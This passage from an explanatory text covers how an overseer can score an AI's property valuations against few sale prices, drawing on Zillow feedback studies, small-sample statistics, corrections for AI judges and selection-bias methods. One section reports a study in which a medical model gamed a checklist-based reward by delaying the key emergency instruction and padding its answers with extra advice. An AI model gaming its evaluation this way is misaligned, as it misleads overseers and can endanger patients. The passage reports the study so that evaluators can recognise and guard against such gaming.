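Fu, Jin and Liu measured this effect using Zillow's pages for about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh. They saved each page roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021, so they knew which Zestimate people could see at each stage. Their 2022 analysis covers 39,407 homes that owners put up for sale.

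A correlation between Zestimates and asking prices would be weak evidence that one affects the other, because both may reflect the same facts about a home. The economists therefore used an instrumental variable, something that shifts the Zestimate but should affect the asking price only through it. Zillow bases each Zestimate partly on comparable homes, some of which are in other neighbourhoods and appear only briefly on the home's page. Sellers and their agents usually look at nearby sales, so they probably don't know about these distant homes. If a rise in the distant homes' estimated values raises a home's Zestimate, and its seller then asks for more, the Zestimate is the likely reason.

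By this method, a 1% higher Zestimate raised the asking price by 0.66%. Among homes with the same asking price, it also raised the sale price by 0.26%. If a Zestimate is 2% higher than it would otherwise have been, a seller who would have asked for $500,000 asks for about $506,600. For a home that would have sold for $500,000, a Zestimate 2% higher after listing adds about $2,600 to the sale price if the asking price stays the same. The 0.26% excludes any effect the Zestimate has on the sale price by raising the asking price.

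The method fails if the distant homes' values reflect something about demand that local sellers know and the study's controls miss. The 2023 revision used a different instrument, the sudden changes in Zestimates when Zillow updated its model in April, June and October 2019. Sellers had no reason to change how they valued bedrooms or floor area on those dates. With this method, a 1% higher Zestimate raised asking prices by 0.73%, close to the earlier result, but raised sale prices by only 0.08%. The sale-price result comes from 1,059 sales and has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.005% to 0.16%. When the economists left out the June update, the effect on sale prices fell to 0.05% and was no longer statistically significant. The evidence that Zestimates influence asking prices is therefore much stronger than the evidence on how much they directly affect sale prices.

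An overseer can work out how such an effect distorts a score. Suppose an estimate is e% above the price that a building would fetch if nobody saw the estimate, and each 1% of that error moves the price by β%. The estimate will then be above the actual sale price by about (1 − β) × e percent. A 10% overestimate shows up as about 7.4% if β is 0.26, and as about 9.2% if β is 0.08. If β were 1, the record would show no errors. More sales would not fix this, because β shrinks the average signed error too.

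The influence may also be uneven. In the 2022 data, sellers and buyers appeared to rely more on a Zestimate that was close to or above what they expected than on one that was well below it. This pattern comes from simple correlations, so it is weaker evidence than the instrumental-variable results. If an estimate of 110 pulls a price up from 100 to 104, but an estimate of 90 pulls it down only to 99, the prices end up 6 below the first estimate and 9 above the second. The AI then appears to estimate too low on average, even though it has no such bias.

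Forecasts about plans can also influence outcomes. If an AI gives a project a 20% chance of success and its sponsor then cuts the budget, the project may fail partly because of the forecast, and the AI gets a good Brier score of 0.04. If managers instead respond to the forecast by fixing the project's problems and it succeeds, the AI scores 0.64, even though its warning was useful.

### The pandemic test

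Zestimates use sale prices, and sale prices respond to Zestimates, so an error in one could feed back into the other and spread to neighbouring homes. Fu and colleagues tested this using the US declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19 on 13 March 2020. For homes already on the market that day, with asking prices set before the shock, they compared the ratio of sale price to asking price with the usual ratio in the same neighbourhood in 2019. They then grouped neighbourhoods by whether the shock had raised prices, lowered them or made little difference.

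If feedback had spread the shock, the groups should have moved further apart after April 2020. The 2022 analysis found no significant divergence in Zestimates, asking prices or sale prices, although homes in the hardest-hit neighbourhoods took longer to sell. But its estimates were imprecise, and the confidence intervals for sale prices include a divergence of several per cent.

The revised analysis compared postal areas instead. For homes listed between May and August 2020, asking prices were 4–5% higher in areas with a positive shock than in areas with a negative shock. By the end of the year the difference had fallen to about 2% and was no longer statistically significant. In a simulation of 10,000 homes, an average 20% error in Zestimates also faded after about 60 weeks. Each response was smaller than the change that caused it, so the error shrank at every step. But the simulation kept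 pulling prices towards a fixed underlying value, so its design favoured this result.

The economists warn that a later shock in the opposite direction could have hidden the feedback, and that small or gradual errors might spread where a large, obvious one did not. Their evidence that errors fade over time should also reassure an overseer only partly. Even if the market corrects itself within a few months, the prices of individual homes may still have moved towards the estimates the overseer wants to test.

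### Rules for AI estimates, and what they cost

Three rules for overseers follow from this evidence, which comes from house sales and tax assessment rather than trials with AI systems.

An overseer should store each estimate, with its date, model version and all inputs, before any sign of the outcome exists. For a building, that means before the owner sets an asking price or a broker approaches buyers. The saved inputs, including any web pages the AI retrieved, let the overseer check that no asking price was among them. They don't show whether the model learned the outcome in training, which is a separate risk when it estimates values for past dates. It also helps to leave a copy with someone outside the company that runs the AI, so nobody can change the record later.

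Storage is cheap, but some inputs, such as tenants' rents, are confidential and need protection. The estimates will also be older when the sales happen. If the market moves at random by 2% a quarter, waiting two quarters adds movement with a standard deviation of 2.8%. Combined with the 12% gap for the invented buildings, that gives 12.3%, a small increase that is worth accepting for a clean record. The overseer still has to correct for the market movement, because the buildings share it.

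The overseer should then score only the stored estimates, including any that the AI later revised or withdrew. This rules out recomputed histories and sales chasing, but it discards data. If 20 of the 60 sold buildings were already on the market when the AI first valued them, only 40 usable sales remain, and the margin of error on the average grows by about 22%. The score may also apply to a model that its developer has since replaced. And it doesn't show how well the AI does with an asking price, which may be what a buyer needs to know. The overseer can address this by keeping two parallel estimates, as Zillow does, but should report both scores and not use one as evidence for the other.

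To deal with the influence of estimates on outcomes, the overseer should withhold some estimates, chosen at random, from the people whose actions decide the outcome. Fu and colleagues say that the ideal test of Zillow's effects would show Zestimates in only a random subset of housing markets. They couldn't run that test because Zillow launched nationwide in 2006. An overseer may have to withhold estimates for whole areas, because nearby homes compete for the same buyers and a visible estimate for one home can affect the sale of another whose estimate is hidden.

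Withholding estimates has the most serious drawbacks of these precautions. If the overseer withholds estimates for 200 of the 1,000 buildings and they sell at the same rate as the rest, only about 12 sales will be free of influence. The standard error of the average signed error from those sales would be about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for all 60 sales. The owners also lose information that may be hard to find elsewhere. Texas doesn't require sellers to disclose sale prices, and asking prices in Austin responded about 15% more strongly to Zestimates than those in Boston and Pittsburgh. Withholding estimates may therefore do the most harm where people have the fewest alternatives. An overseer couldn't justify withholding some judgments at all, such as an AI's warning that a bridge may collapse.

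## How much a small number of outcomes can show

A small sample limits what an overseer can conclude, even when the record is clean. To isolate that limit, we assume for now that the 60 sold buildings are a random sample of the 1,000. In practice, owners choose which buildings to sell, which adds selection bias to the sampling error.

The standard error of an average is the standard deviation of the cases divided by the square root of their number. For 60 gaps with a standard deviation of 12%, that is 12 / √60, or about 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which is about 3 points here. Intervals built this way contain the true average in about 95% of samples.

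| Measure | Result for the 60 sales | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average signed error | 0% | −3.0% to +3.0% |
| Average absolute error | 9.6% | 7.7% to 11.4% |
| Estimates within 10% of the price | 60% | 47% to 71% |
| Estimates that miss the price by over 40% | 0% | 0% to 4.9% |

These sales would support the claim that the average absolute error is below 12%, if the gaps follow a bell curve. They only just support the claim that the average signed error is no more than 3% in either direction. If the gaps had averaged +1%, the interval would have run from −2% to +4%, and the overseer could not have certified this second claim. Halving a margin of error generally takes four times as many cases.

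### Rare failures and the rule of three

The last row of the table assumes that none of the 60 estimates contained a gross error, meaning a miss of over 40% of the price. If r is the share of all estimates with a gross error, the chance that 60 random sales show none is (1 − r)⁶⁰. The overseer finds the r that makes this chance 5%, because a higher rate would probably have produced at least one gross error.

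Taking logarithms gives 60 × ln(1 − r) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When r is small, ln(1 − r) is close to −r, so r is about 3/60, or 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n random cases show no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. So even if 60 sales reveal no gross errors, there could still be nearly 50 among the 1,000 buildings.

The overseer would need about 300 sales without a gross error to certify that no more than one estimate in 100 contains one. One gross error among the 60 would raise the upper limit from 4.9% to 7.7%.

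The 60 sales provide almost no evidence about whether large errors follow a bell curve, and the US appraisals that Cannon and Cole studied had more large misses than a bell curve would produce. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 12% gives a lower figure, about one gross error in 1,150 estimates, but that figure could be too low.

### Telling two systems apart

Comparing two similar systems takes more outcomes than most overseers will have. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for tests of language models. If each system answers every question once, it reduces to

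n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v / d²

Here d is the true difference between the systems' average scores, and v is the variance of the difference between their scores on a single question. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. In Miller's example, v is 1/9 and the systems differ by three percentage points, so the test needs 969 questions.

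The variance v is smaller when both systems judge the same cases and tend to do badly on the same ones. Two AIs may both overlook damp in a building, or both estimate less than the sale price because the buyer overpaid. A paired comparison subtracts one system's error from the other's for each building, so much of the error they share cancels out. If the two systems value different buildings, one may look better only because its buildings were easier.

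For the invented buildings, a bell curve implies that absolute errors have a standard deviation of about 7.2 points. If that holds for both systems, Miller's formula gives these figures:

| Comparison | Sales needed to detect a 1-point difference | Smallest difference that 60 sales would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| Different buildings for each system | 820 per system | 3.7 points |
| Same buildings, errors correlated at 0.5 | 410 | 2.6 points |
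| Same buildings, errors correlated at 0.8 | 160 | 1.7 points |

At 60 sales a year, 410 sales would take almost seven years.

Repeated answers can also help, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analyst treats two typical models' scores as separate samples, they must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the scores problem by problem reduces this to 8 points. Pairing them and averaging each model's scores over many attempts reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

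An overseer could similarly have each AI value every building several times before any sale, and average the errors. This reduces the noise from the AI, but not the noise from having only 60 buildings. In paired comparisons of language models, Wang found that the noise from the models was usually larger than the noise from the limited number of questions. This may not hold for valuations, since an AI might give nearly the same figure every time.

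### Outcomes that move together

All these calculations assume that each sale provides independent evidence. Suppose instead that every building sells two quarters after its valuation, in the same market. As in the earlier example, market movement adds an error with a standard deviation of 2.8%, and all 60 gaps share it. The standard error of their average becomes √(12²/60 + 2.8²), or 3.2 points, and the margin of error grows from 3 points to more than 6.

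The effective sample size measures this loss. If every two gaps have correlation ρ, n gaps give as much information about the average as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent gaps. In this example ρ is about 0.05, so the 60 sales give about as much information as 15 independent ones. If all 1,000 buildings sold in the same quarter, they would give only as much as about 19. The overseer would learn far more from 60 sales spread over several years and cities.

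Pairing does not fully solve this problem. If one AI's valuations are generally 3% lower than another's, a falling market will make the lower one look better on most of the 60 buildings at once.

Tests of language models have the same weakness when their questions come in groups. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the grouping tripled the standard error, equivalent to losing about nine-tenths of the questions. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing (2026) found that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40–60% too small, so correct margins would be 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide.

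### A pilot with six successes

In July 2026, Manchuliantsau tested RouteCast, a system that scores the plans of start-ups. Language models can supply some of its inputs, but a fixed formula computes the final score. The pilot covered 26 companies that took part in Y Combinator, a US start-up programme, between 2012 and 2014. The company descriptions were meant to contain only what people knew at the time. The main analysis left out five companies with mixed outcomes. Of the other 21, six succeeded and 15 did not.

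RouteCast's AUC was 0.756, which means it ranked the successful company higher in 68 of the 90 pairs of one success and one failure. To estimate the uncertainty, Manchuliantsau repeatedly drew 21 companies at random from the 21, allowing repeats, and recalculated the AUC each time. The 95% interval ran from 0.471, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.980, almost perfect.

The AUC depends heavily on one company in the table of individual cases. A local delivery business that became a strong success scored higher than only three of the 15 failures. Without that company, the AUC would have been 0.87. By a standard approximation, reducing the margin of error to 0.05 would take about 500 companies with the same share of successes.

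Manchuliantsau also used a language model as an AI judge to rate the same companies. Its AUC was 0.678 (interval 0.419 to 0.897) when the descriptions omitted company names and 0.761 (0.515 to 0.944) when they included them. Names might well help a model, because its training data may include what later happened to the companies. But the intervals mostly overlap, and Manchuliantsau gives no paired interval for the difference. The experiment is a reason to hide names, but it does not establish that the judge drew on outcomes in its training data.

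Hiding the names may not have been enough either. The case table marks four of the six successes as recognisable, but only two of the 15 failures. Ranking the companies only by whether they were recognisable, with those that were placed first, would have given an AUC of 0.77, higher than RouteCast or either version of the judge.

The pilot included one paired comparison that Manchuliantsau had planned in advance. Splitting each plan into stages and scoring them separately changed the AUC by −0.144, with an interval from −0.471 to +0.176. Manchuliantsau calls the two methods indistinguishable on these companies. The interval allows for a large loss or a considerable gain, so the result does not show that the methods are equally good.

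### Adding many cheap scores to a few trusted ones

An overseer who cannot get more trusted results may be able to get many cheap, imperfect ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines the two. It takes the average of the cheap scores and corrects it using the cases that have both kinds of score:

estimate = average cheap score on the unlabelled cases − average of (cheap score − trusted label) on the labelled cases

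Suppose the AI writes a report to justify each of its 1,000 valuations, and the overseer wants to know how many are sound. An expert reads 60 chosen at random and passes 42 (70%). An AI judge reads all 1,000. It passes 48 of the expert's 60 (80%) and 78% of the other 940. On the 60 reports that both read, the judge's pass rate was 10 points higher than the expert's, so the estimate for the whole set is 78 − 10 = 68%.

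The margin of error must cover uncertainty about the correction as well as about the judge's average. Angelopoulos and colleagues give it as

1.96 × √(variance of (cheap score − label) / n + variance of cheap scores / N)

where n is the number of labelled cases and N the number of unlabelled ones. Suppose the judge passed eight reports that the expert failed, and failed two that the expert passed. The variance of the differences is then 0.157, and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.157/60 + 0.172/940), or 10.4 points. The expert's 60 labels alone would give 70% with a margin of 11.6 points. The judge's scores alone would give about 78% with a margin of less than 3 points, which looks precise but ignores the judge's leniency.

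A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge's scores less weight when they track the labels poorly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, uses a formula for how many trusted labels the combination is worth:

effective labels = n / (1 − ρ²(1 − n/N))

Here N is the total number of cases, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the trusted labels. In the example ρ² is about 0.34, so the 60 labels count as 88. Having a machine read 940 more reports therefore adds as much as 28 more expert readings. This may be good value, but the gain is much smaller than a reader might expect from 940 more scores.

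The method depends on the labelled cases representing the whole, as they do in a random audit, where chance alone decides which cases an expert checks. If the expert read only the shortest reports and the judge was most lenient on long ones, the correction would be too small. Some cases can be more likely to be checked than others, as long as the overseer knows each case's chance of selection. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) covers the case where an algorithm chooses which comparisons people label. The paper's method weights each label by the inverse of that comparison's chance of selection.

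The judge must also be independent of the labels. Arawjo warns that even adjusting the judge's instructions after looking at the disagreements counts as cheating, because the judge will then make fewer errors on the labelled cases than elsewhere. The labels used to improve a judge should be separate from those used to correct its results. Arawjo's software reports no corrected results with fewer than 15 labels per group, and Arawjo recommends at least 30.

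The method also doesn't improve every kind of estimate. Combining the AI's valuations with 60 sale prices could give a good estimate of the average value of all 1,000 buildings, because the valuations track the large differences between cheap and expensive ones. It wouldn't improve the estimate of the AI's average error, because that error is the correction term, which still comes from only 60 sales.

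### Correcting AI judges in practice

Researchers often check an AI judge against a small set of human ratings, find good agreement, and then analyse the judge's scores as if people had given them. Arawjo shows how this can go wrong with 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six AI judges scored every essay, and their average agreed with trained raters well enough to count as "substantial agreement" on a common scale. There was a highly significant difference between topics in the judges' scores (p = 0.0002), but no significant difference in the raters' scores for all the essays (p = 0.47). This happened mainly because the judges scored essays on one topic about 0.15 points too high on a five-point scale.

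With 30 human ratings per topic, the corrected analysis found no significant difference (p = 0.31). Arawjo repeated the analysis 300 times, randomly choosing which essays had human ratings each time, and it gave a false alarm 5% of the time, as intended. Each set of 30 ratings had an effective sample size of about 47.

In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement was around 0.8 to 0.9, which researchers often call almost perfect. This is probably because even a small systematic bias looks statistically significant when a judge has little random error. The correction is therefore still needed even when agreement is good enough to justify using a judge.

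A different correction uses the judge's error rates. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, consider a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. If half of all answers are correct, this judge will pass 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60% of them. Anyone who knows the two error rates can work backwards from 60% to 50%:

true share correct = (share passed + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1)

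Estimating the error rates takes many labels, even with unlimited scores from the judge. Lee and colleagues estimate that an interval less than 10 points wide takes about 200 labels when the judge passes 30% of answers. That is an easy case, because this judge would pass 30% even if every answer were wrong, and the interval cannot extend below zero. If the judge passed 70%, their formula would give more than 500 labels.

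With this approach, the labelled cases need not contain the same share of correct answers as the rest, whereas prediction-powered inference can be biased when the shares differ. But the approach assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in both sets. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing two small language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead over Qwen in percentage points, with 95% intervals, when a third model, Mistral Large, was the judge.

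| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's scores, uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Error-rate correction, one set of labels for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| PPI++, separate labels for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the uncorrected scores put it well behind Qwen, and the shared correction made the error much worse. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, though it did better with Qwen's. The correction divides by a measure of how well the judge separates right from wrong answers, so a small value magnifies any mismatch between the two models. Using separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but the interval still missed the true value. Fiedler advises treating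 every estimate with caution when the judge is this poor.

### When a judge's scores shape the system

Developers also use judges to improve a system, for example by keeping whichever instructions score best. In a November 2026 article, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI*, Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues argue that such a judge becomes "part of the intervention it was built to measure". Selecting instructions this way favours whatever the judge rewards, including errors it does not detect.

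This can make an old correction too small, as the invented reports show. The judge passed 40 of the 42 reports that the expert considered sound, but also eight of the 18 that the expert failed. Suppose the developer has the AI rewrite each rejected report until the judge accepts it, and the rewrites resemble the original reports in quality. The judge will pass every final report, but only 40 in 48 of them, or 83%, will be sound, up from about 70% before. The judge's pass rate will then be 17 points too high instead of 10, and an overseer who still subtracted 10 points would report that 90% of the reports were sound.

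Tuning can also make a system worse. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe a study in which a medical model earned points for each item on a checklist. It learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up the lost points by adding extra advice. Its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's on criteria that doctors had written and the developers had kept out of training. In another study, new instructions reduced unsafe overconfidence by 24.7 points according to one judge, but only 13.1 points according to a judge from a different model family. The instructions also reduced correct diagnoses by 2 to 58 points, depending on the model.

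Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend comparing the changed system with the old one on cases not used in development. The assessors should be independent of the judge and not know which system produced which answer. Once the results start to guide further revisions, these cases are no longer independent of development. An overseer with 60 expert labels could use them all on one such test and have none left to test the next version.

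The paper that proposes these requirements acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether they are practical. It reviewed studies of clinical models trained on judges' scores, and none had prospectively tested whether an AI judge's labels could replace clinicians' labels.

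## Which assets sell, and how to correct for it

The margins of error for the 60 sold buildings were calculated as if the 60 were a random sample of the 1,000. But a building sells only when its owner wants to sell and a buyer meets the owner's price. If either decision is related to the AI's error, the average error on the sold buildings will differ from the average on all 1,000.

### Why some assets sell and others don't

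An owner in no hurry can refuse every bid below a minimum, called the reservation price, so the building sells only if a buyer values it highly enough. Yiu and Cheung assumed that the particular buyer's effect on the price averages zero. That may be true across all potential bidders, but the average is probably above zero across completed sales, because owners reject low bids.

Success also attracts buyers. A fast-growing start-up can raise money from new investors, and each funding round puts a value on the company. A struggling start-up may go years without a round.

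Distress has the opposite effect, because debt, divorce and death force some owners to sell. Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren (2016) point out in *Does it Pay to Invest in Art?* that foreclosures made up a disproportionate share of US home sales when the housing bubble collapsed, and that those homes had probably lost value at a different rate from the rest. But a fall in value can also prevent a sale, because owners who owe more than their home is worth may be unable to move.

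The mix of assets that sell changes with the market. In *US commercial real estate indices*, Haurin infers that the institutional investors who report to NCREIF tended to sell their worst properties in the slump of the early 1990s and their best in the upswing later that decade. Haurin suggests that cautious pension funds may want to get rid of poor performers in a slump, and may then sell their best properties to improve their results. Haurin drew this inference by comparing price indices, without evidence from asking the investors why they sold.

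What makes a building sell matters to an overseer only if it is related to the AI's error. Suppose half-empty offices rarely sell, but the AI is no more likely to overvalue them than other buildings. The sold buildings then still give the right average error. If the AI does overvalue half-empty offices, and the overseer knows which buildings are half-empty, giving more weight to the few that sold can correct the average. Correction is harder when nobody recorded the relevant feature. For example, a newly refurbished lobby could make a building worth more than the AI's estimate and also attract buyers, so that buildings the AI undervalues sell more often.

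### A model of prices and sales

Statisticians describe this case with two equations, one for the AI's error and one for whether a sale reveals it:

gap = μ + ε

the building sells if C + η > 0

- **gap** is the signed error that a sale of the building would reveal, in per cent (positive if the estimate is too low).
- **μ** is the average gap for all 1,000 buildings, which is the AI's true bias.
- **ε** is the rest of the building's gap. It averages zero over all the buildings and has standard deviation σ.
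- **C** is a number that sets how common sales are.
- **η** stands for everything else that makes this building more or less likely to sell. It follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
- **ρ** is the correlation between ε and η. If it is positive, buildings that the AI undervalues are more likely to sell.

Φ(C) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below C, which here equals the share of buildings that sell. φ(C) is the height of the curve at C.

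If ε and η follow a joint normal distribution, ε is the sum of ρση and a part independent of η. That part averages zero among sold buildings, as it does among all buildings, so the average ε among sold buildings is ρσ times their average η.

A building sells when η is above −C. The average of a standard bell curve above a cut-off is the height of the curve at the cut-off divided by the area above it. (The slope of φ(x) is −xφ(x), so adding up xφ(x) from the cut-off upwards gives the height there.) The curve is symmetrical, so the height at −C is φ(C) and the area above −C is Φ(C). Hence:

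bias from selection = ρ × σ × φ(C) / Φ(C)

The fraction at the end is called the inverse Mills ratio. With 60 sales out of 1,000, Φ(C) is 6%, so C = −1.555, φ(C) = 0.119 and the ratio is 1.985. If the standard deviation is 12% and the correlation is 0.2, the bias is 0.2 × 12 × 1.985, or 4.8 percentage points, so an AI with no bias of its own would seem to value buildings too low by that amount.

The 60 invented gaps averaged zero, so if the correlation is 0.2, the AI's estimates are on average about 4.8 points too high for all 1,000 buildings and about 5.1 points too high for the 940 unsold ones.

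A correlation of 0.2 is fairly mild. For an unbiased AI, it means a building worth 12% more than its estimate has an 8.3% chance of selling within the year, while one worth 12% less has a 3.7% chance. The table gives the bias in percentage points for other cases, with the standard deviation still at 12%.

| Share of buildings that sell | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
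| 6% | 2.4 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

The bias falls slowly as more buildings sell. Even if half of them sold, a correlation of 0.2 would produce an error of almost two points.

An overseer who plotted the gaps for the 60 sold buildings would see an ordinary bell curve, with almost no sign of the problem. With a correlation of 0.2, the standard deviation of the gaps would be 11.8% instead of 12%. Their skewness would be below 0.001, while chance alone typically produces about 0.3 in a sample of 60.

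### Heckman's correction

James Heckman's *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (1979) treats the bias as the result of leaving a variable, the inverse Mills ratio, out of a regression. The remedy is to estimate that variable and add it to the regression, which requires information on the unsold buildings as well as the sold ones.

The first step uses all 1,000 buildings to model how the chance of a sale depends on recorded features, then computes the ratio for each sold building. The second step regresses the sold buildings' gaps on the ratio and any other relevant features. The coefficient on the ratio estimates ρσ, and the remaining terms estimate the gap without selection. Heckman applied the method to women's labour supply, where researchers can see wages only for women in paid work.

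The correction works only if the ratio varies between buildings for reasons unrelated to the AI's error. If every building had the same 6% chance of selling, the ratio would be 1.985 for all of them, and no regression could show whether a bias of 4.8 points came from selection or from the AI. The overseer needs an instrumental variable, which here is something that affects whether a building sells but doesn't affect the gap. The distant comparable homes in the Zillow study were also an instrumental variable, but this one has to shift the chance of a sale.

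Suppose such a variable splits the buildings into two groups of 500. In group A, 9% sell (45 sales), and in group B, 3% sell (15 sales). The ratios are 1.80 and 2.27. If the AI is unbiased and the correlation is 0.2, the average gap should be about +4.3% in group A and +5.4% in group B. Group B has the larger gap because only its more extreme buildings sell. A line through these two points gives a gap of zero at a ratio of zero, where selection has no effect, which is correct for an unbiased AI.

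With 60 sales, though, this correction would be too imprecise to be useful. Its standard error is about 15 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for the simple average, because it extends a line far beyond two noisy points that lie close together. The overseer would need roughly 90 times as many sales to make the correction as precise as the simple average is with 60.

An analyst without such a variable can still run the regression if recorded features, such as size and location, affect the chance of a sale. But if the same features also affect the gap, only the ratio's curvature distinguishes the two effects, and that curvature comes from the assumed bell curve. If the real distribution has a different shape, the correction may add error where there was none.

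### Companies that get a value only when they raise money

The effect can be large in venture capital, which is investment in young private companies. Outsiders learn what such a company is worth when it raises money, when another firm buys it, or when it sells shares to the public. All three are more likely after the company has done well.

*The risk and return of venture capital* (Cochrane, 2005) considers an extreme example in which every company goes public at the moment its value has grown tenfold. Every recorded return is then the same, whatever happened to the other companies, so the returns depend only on the rule for going public. The timing is more informative. If 10% of companies go public within a year, then the top 10% of one-year returns must start at a tenfold gain. The average return grows in proportion to time, while the spread of returns grows with the square root of time,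 so the fractions of companies that go public at different ages can be used to estimate the two separately.

In the full model, a company's value changes at random every three months. The chance of a new valuation rises smoothly with the value, and companies with low values may close. Cochrane looked for the growth rate, spread and exit rules that best fitted the observed returns, closures and companies still waiting. Before this correction, the average log return (the logarithm of the growth in value) was 108% over the whole time from investment to exit, which could be several years. At that return, an investment almost triples. After the correction, the average was 15% a year, though part of the drop reflects the change of units.

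*Risk and Return Characteristics of Venture Capital-Backed Entrepreneurial Companies* (Korteweg and Sorensen, 2011) uses 5,501 funding rounds at 1,934 US companies between 1987 and 2005 to estimate each company's value in every month between its rounds. The first equation in its model describes how a company's value changes from month to month, partly with the stock market and partly at random. The second describes how a new valuation is more likely when the company's value is higher.

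Suppose a company is worth $10 million at one round and $20 million at the next, two years later. A smooth path between them would pass through about $14 million after a year. Korteweg and Sorensen's method tends to estimate a lower value, because a company worth $14 million would have been more likely to raise money, and this one did not. The method draws a possible path for every company, re-estimates both equations from those paths, and repeats the process thousands of times.

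They report two main results against a standard regression that ignores selection:

- **Alpha**, the return beyond what the company's exposure to the market would justify, fell by about 40%. The uncorrected estimates ranged from 5.2% to 7.9% a month, and the main corrected ones from 3.3% to 3.5%.
- **Beta**, the percentage by which a company's value tends to move when the market moves 1%, rose by about 20%, to around 2.8.

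The fall in alpha is better supported than the rise in beta. Korteweg and Sorensen's simulation method gave a beta of 2.66 without the selection equation and 2.75 with it, so most of the 20% rise seems to come from the change of method, not from selection.

Cochrane's estimates of beta differ far more, averaging 0.6 for returns from one funding round to the next, even though he used an earlier version of the same database. Korteweg and Sorensen attribute the difference to their richer model, and also note that Cochrane's version had unreliable dates for company closures. Both studies find that selection inflates returns, but an investor would draw opposite conclusions about risk from them, because a beta of 0.6 means that company values tend to move less than the market, and a beta of 2.8 means that they tend to move almost three times as much.

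Both corrections also start from incomplete records. Korteweg and Sorensen did not know the final outcome for 43% of their companies. The database was more likely to contain valuations for companies that had gone public or been bought, so they drew a subsample with the right share of each kind of exit. They then assumed that, among companies with the same kind of exit, those with valuations were typical. If that is wrong, the data have a second selection problem that their equations do not correct for.

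Better records can partly replace a statistical correction. *Evaluating Selection Bias in Early-Stage Investment Returns*, by Kisseleva, Mjøs and Robinson, uses Norwegian tax data on share transactions in almost every new company founded between 2004 and 2018, including sales between investors when the company was not raising money. Venture-backed companies were worth an average of 2.6 times the money invested according to their funding rounds, but 2.0 times once the researchers counted failed companies. Only 928 of the 124,348 new companies had venture backing, so even a complete record of venture investments provides little information about start-ups in general.

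### Paintings that sell at a gain or a large loss

The formula above has a single correlation, so it implies that the chance of a sale rises steadily with the gap, but art auction data suggest that the relationship can be more complicated. Korteweg, Kräussl and Verwijmeren followed 32,928 paintings that sold at least twice between 1960 and 2013, with an average of 9.4 years between sales.

They could not rely on Heckman's two-step method because it treats every observation as independent, and a painting's price this year depends on its price last year. A year without a sale is therefore evidence about the prices before and after it. They adapted Korteweg and Sorensen's method and allowed the chance of a sale to change slope, and to jump, at the point where a painting's return since purchase goes from a loss to a gain.

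The resulting curve is a lopsided V. A year after purchase, a painting that had gained 10% had a 5.3% chance of selling within the next year. The chance was 5.1% for a tiny gain, 4.0% for a tiny loss and 4.5% for a loss of 10%. Owners were therefore most reluctant to sell at a small loss and more willing to sell at a large one.

Gains were still more common than losses among the sales, which inflated the record. The correction lowered the average annual return from 8.7% to 6.3%. An index that started at 100 in 1960 reached 5,429 by 2013 without the correction and about 1,895 with it. In a severe slump the bias could reverse, because large losses became more likely to appear. This also made the uncorrected index more volatile, with a standard deviation of 13.8% a year, compared with 11.4% after the correction.

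Failed auctions added some evidence about unsold paintings. A seller sets a secret minimum price, which auction rules keep at or below the low end of the auction house's published estimate. If no bid reaches the minimum, Korteweg and colleagues can infer that the painting was worth less than the low estimate. They had 3,854 failed sales from 2007 onwards, and including them lowered the index by up to 3.1%, though the difference had almost disappeared by 2013. An overseer could draw a similar inference from a building that failed to sell at its asking price.

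The correction is limited because the sample includes only paintings that came back to auction and sold, while the database covers 2.3 million paintings. A painting that fell out of fashion and never returned to auction would not be in the sample, so the true average return may be lower than 6.3%.

A V-shape would distort an AI's record differently from a steady rise. Suppose a building whose price would differ from the AI's estimate by more than 12%, in either direction, is twice as likely to sell as one with a smaller gap. High and low misses cancel, so the average signed error is still right. But the average absolute error is 11.7% among sold buildings, compared with 9.6% for all buildings, so the AI looks less accurate than it is. This is only an illustration, because the art study measured gains since purchase, not gaps from an estimate.

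### Offices and houses, where the effect was smaller

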